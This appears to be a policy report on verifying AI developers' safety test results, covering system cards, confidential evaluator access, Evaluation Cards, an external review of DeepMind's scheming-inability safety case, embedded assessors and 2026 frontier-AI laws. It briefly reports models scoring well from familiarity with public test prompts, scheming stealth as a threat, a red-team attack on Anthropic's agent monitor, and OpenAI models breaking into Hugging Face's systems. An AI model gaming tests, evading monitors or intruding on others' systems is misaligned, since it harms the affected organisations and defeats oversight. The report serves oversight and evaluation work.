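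When Google did publish a card, it was deliberately incomplete. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), last updated on May 9, states that a detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 series became generally available. By that date, the model had been in public use for about six weeks. The pledges were voluntary, and Fortune's article mentions no penalty for breaking them.

### The developers' reasons for withholding details

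Once a test is public, developers can train on its prompts, deliberately or by accident. Later scores may then reflect familiarity with the test instead of safer behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives this as a reason not to release exact prompts. It recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

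A model could learn to pass a test from published prompts, which is a sound reason to keep current prompts private. That reason doesn't apply to the number of prompts, the grader's error rates or the safeguard settings, and it is weak for prompts the developer no longer uses, such as the attack-planning prompts OpenAI dropped from its image test. Publishing a sample of the harmless-looking ones would probably do little to weaken OpenAI's current testing.

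Confidential access would solve the rest of the problem, since an assessor can read prompts without publishing them. Outside organisations can also run private tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. However, OpenAI's part of the exercise had no section on images, and a competitor is not a neutral judge.

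Developers also worry that publishing test details will help attackers. This is a strong reason to withhold jailbreaks and biology questions, but a much weaker one for withholding many of the ordinary image tests that developers describe in a sentence or two. A jailbreak template may work on hundreds of requests, and a virology question may contain hints useful to someone building a weapon, but an attacker learns nothing from a photograph of mourners paired with a request for a joke about them.

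*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that disclosure helps defenders more in some fields than in others. They warned against simply copying the rules that software companies use for reporting security flaws. A company can often fix a software bug soon after someone reports it, but retraining a model to resist a jailbreak may take longer and may not fully work.

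Confidential access would also meet this concern, and developers accepted something close to it in 2024. The Seoul commitments let a company withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but the company was still supposed to share the details with its home government. A developer that relies on this exception should at least be able to say who has seen the withheld material.

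A developer can test versions of its model that don't refuse requests, read the model's private reasoning and study records of real use. Outside evaluators who lack this access are more likely to miss failures, according to research summarised in *Autonomous Research Agents*. But the developer controls the access and can give it to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which makes the case for outside risk assessment, notes that evaluators need both access to the models and the developer's permission.

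Some developers already give outside evaluators part of this access. Anthropic provides versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, although it ran most of the tests in its September card itself. Wider access would take up staff time and expose commercial secrets. These drawbacks justify limiting the number of assessors and setting rules for them, but not excluding them altogether.

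If access is confidential, the public would have to trust the assessor, so the assessor's report would need to state what they saw, what the company refused to show them and who paid for the work. A small group of approved experts would also miss things that a large and varied public notices. The California report lists scale and diversity among the main strengths of outside evaluation, along with freedom from commercial ties to the developer. Redmond, a blind user, discovered by using GPT-4V that it could name a person without being asked. Confidential review should therefore add to open testing of public models without restricting it.

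### Standard reporting formats

A common format would make omissions easier to see. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues launched Evaluation Cards, a public tool that puts results from many sources into the same structure. The tool identifies what each score measures, from the family of tests down to the subset and scoring rule. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can find out that this is its accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-problem version, as reported by one particular organisation.

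The tool then checks whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test, how much documentation is missing, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. It has one view for researchers and another in plain language for policymakers. It gives no grades and sets no pass mark. Across 635 benchmarks, the median entry had only 10.7% of the information the format specifies. Every entry included a score, but none linked to a plan registered before the test.

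Registering image tests before running them would help most with selective disclosure, because readers could see when a result was missing from the system card. A developer could keep the prompts secret and register only the categories, the number of prompts, the grader and the score it would count as a failure. It could still drop or change a test later, but it would have to explain why.

Reuel and colleagues note that their completeness score measures whether information is present, not whether the test is good. A developer could fill in every field for a set of picture puzzles that no real user would write. The minimum settings the tool checks, such as maximum answer length, also leave out some that matter for images, such as the resolution at which the model received them. A complete form can still contain a wrong number, because nobody has rerun the test.

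### Outside review of a safety argument

Outsiders can also examine the reasoning that connects test results to a safety claim. A safety case sets out this reasoning as a structured argument, with evidence for each step. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini didn't have both.

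*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it, roughly four person-months in total. They first looked for undefined terms and found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by Google's approximately 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google had used the argument in its decision to release the model.

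They then looked for counterexamples to the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The accident undermines the claim because the update got past the company's ordinary controls without any stealth.

The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on Google's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Similarly, the refusal rate in an image test may be good evidence of how a model responds to the test prompts but weak evidence of how it responds to users' own photographs.

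Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing the tests behind it, which made their review possible. But they had little contact with the company and could assess only what it had disclosed, so their review checks the argument's logic but not the numbers. They recommend that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

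Time is another obstacle. One round of comments on one argument took four person-months, and developers often release new models within months of each other. Reviewers could start earlier in development, or concentrate on the parts of the argument that change between models.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to employees', usually in the company's offices. The evaluators could use internal systems, interview staff and read unpublished documents. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already work this way.

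METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI company in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

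The OpenAI visit shows that on-site access alone isn't enough. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

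Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely dislikes. The evaluator would tell readers when a redaction affected the conclusions. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluator why. These terms matter because an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for future access may hesitate to criticise it.

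An embedded assessor could answer in a few days some questions about image safety that outsiders can only guess at. The assessor could count the prompts, relabel a sample of the grader's decisions, check whether training examples overlap with the test, and rerun the test on the released product. Embedding an assessor would do more to confirm a reported score than any other remedy. But the proposal focuses on the risks of AI agents working inside the company, as did both assessments in 2026. It proposes that later assessments go further, and tests of harmful images would be a sensible addition.

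### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the four main sets of rules for developers of advanced models requires anyone to check an ordinary image-safety score. The table shows what each set covers.

| Rules | Status | Do they cover ordinary image harms? | Must anyone verify the reported results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only catastrophic risk | No |
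| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, only catastrophic risk | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No, only catastrophic risk | Partly: annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 |
| European Union, general-purpose AI rules and code of practice | Rules have applied since August 2025 | Partly, if the harm is large enough to count as a systemic risk | Partly: independent evaluators for systemic risks, with exceptions |

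California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they release them. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition could cover the risk of an image model helping a novice make a biological weapon, but it would not cover the risk of one producing fake nudes of a classmate.

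California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the law doesn't directly require developers to use outside evaluators. Developers must also send the state confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that inflated its model's refusal rate for sexual images normally wouldn't violate that ban, though it might violate general laws against deceiving consumers.

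New York's RAISE Act will impose duties similar to California's. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York would learn of serious failures sooner than California, which allows 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't make anyone check the test scores in a system card.

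Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest of the three laws. It requires developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and their safeguards against them, and to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law with such an audit requirement, and the audits begin in 2028.

Charnock and colleagues quote wording that calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could therefore establish, without rerunning a company's tests, whether it had published its framework and done what the law requires. This would still be useful. For example, if a company promised in its framework to use outside testers for biology and then didn't, an auditor with access to its records could find out.

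The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher. Chae and colleagues criticise this reliance on computing power because it excludes many widely used models. An image generator below both thresholds can still cause a lot of harm.

Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks, including sexual images made without consent. This is the only one of the four sets of rules that gives developers a clear reason to assess such images as part of their risk management. A tool that produced millions of fake images might count as a systemic risk, though a single image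 would not.

The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it doesn't have to do so for each release. The regulator may therefore have seen evidence consistent with a published image score, or it may never have looked at the score.

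Other laws deal with image harms directly. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people applies whether or not the model is large enough to pose a systemic risk, and Ofcom can examine how X assessed the risks of Grok's editing feature. These laws govern what a product does and how a service manages its risks. A company can comply with them without letting anyone check the numbers in its system card, and accurate numbers don't show that it has complied.
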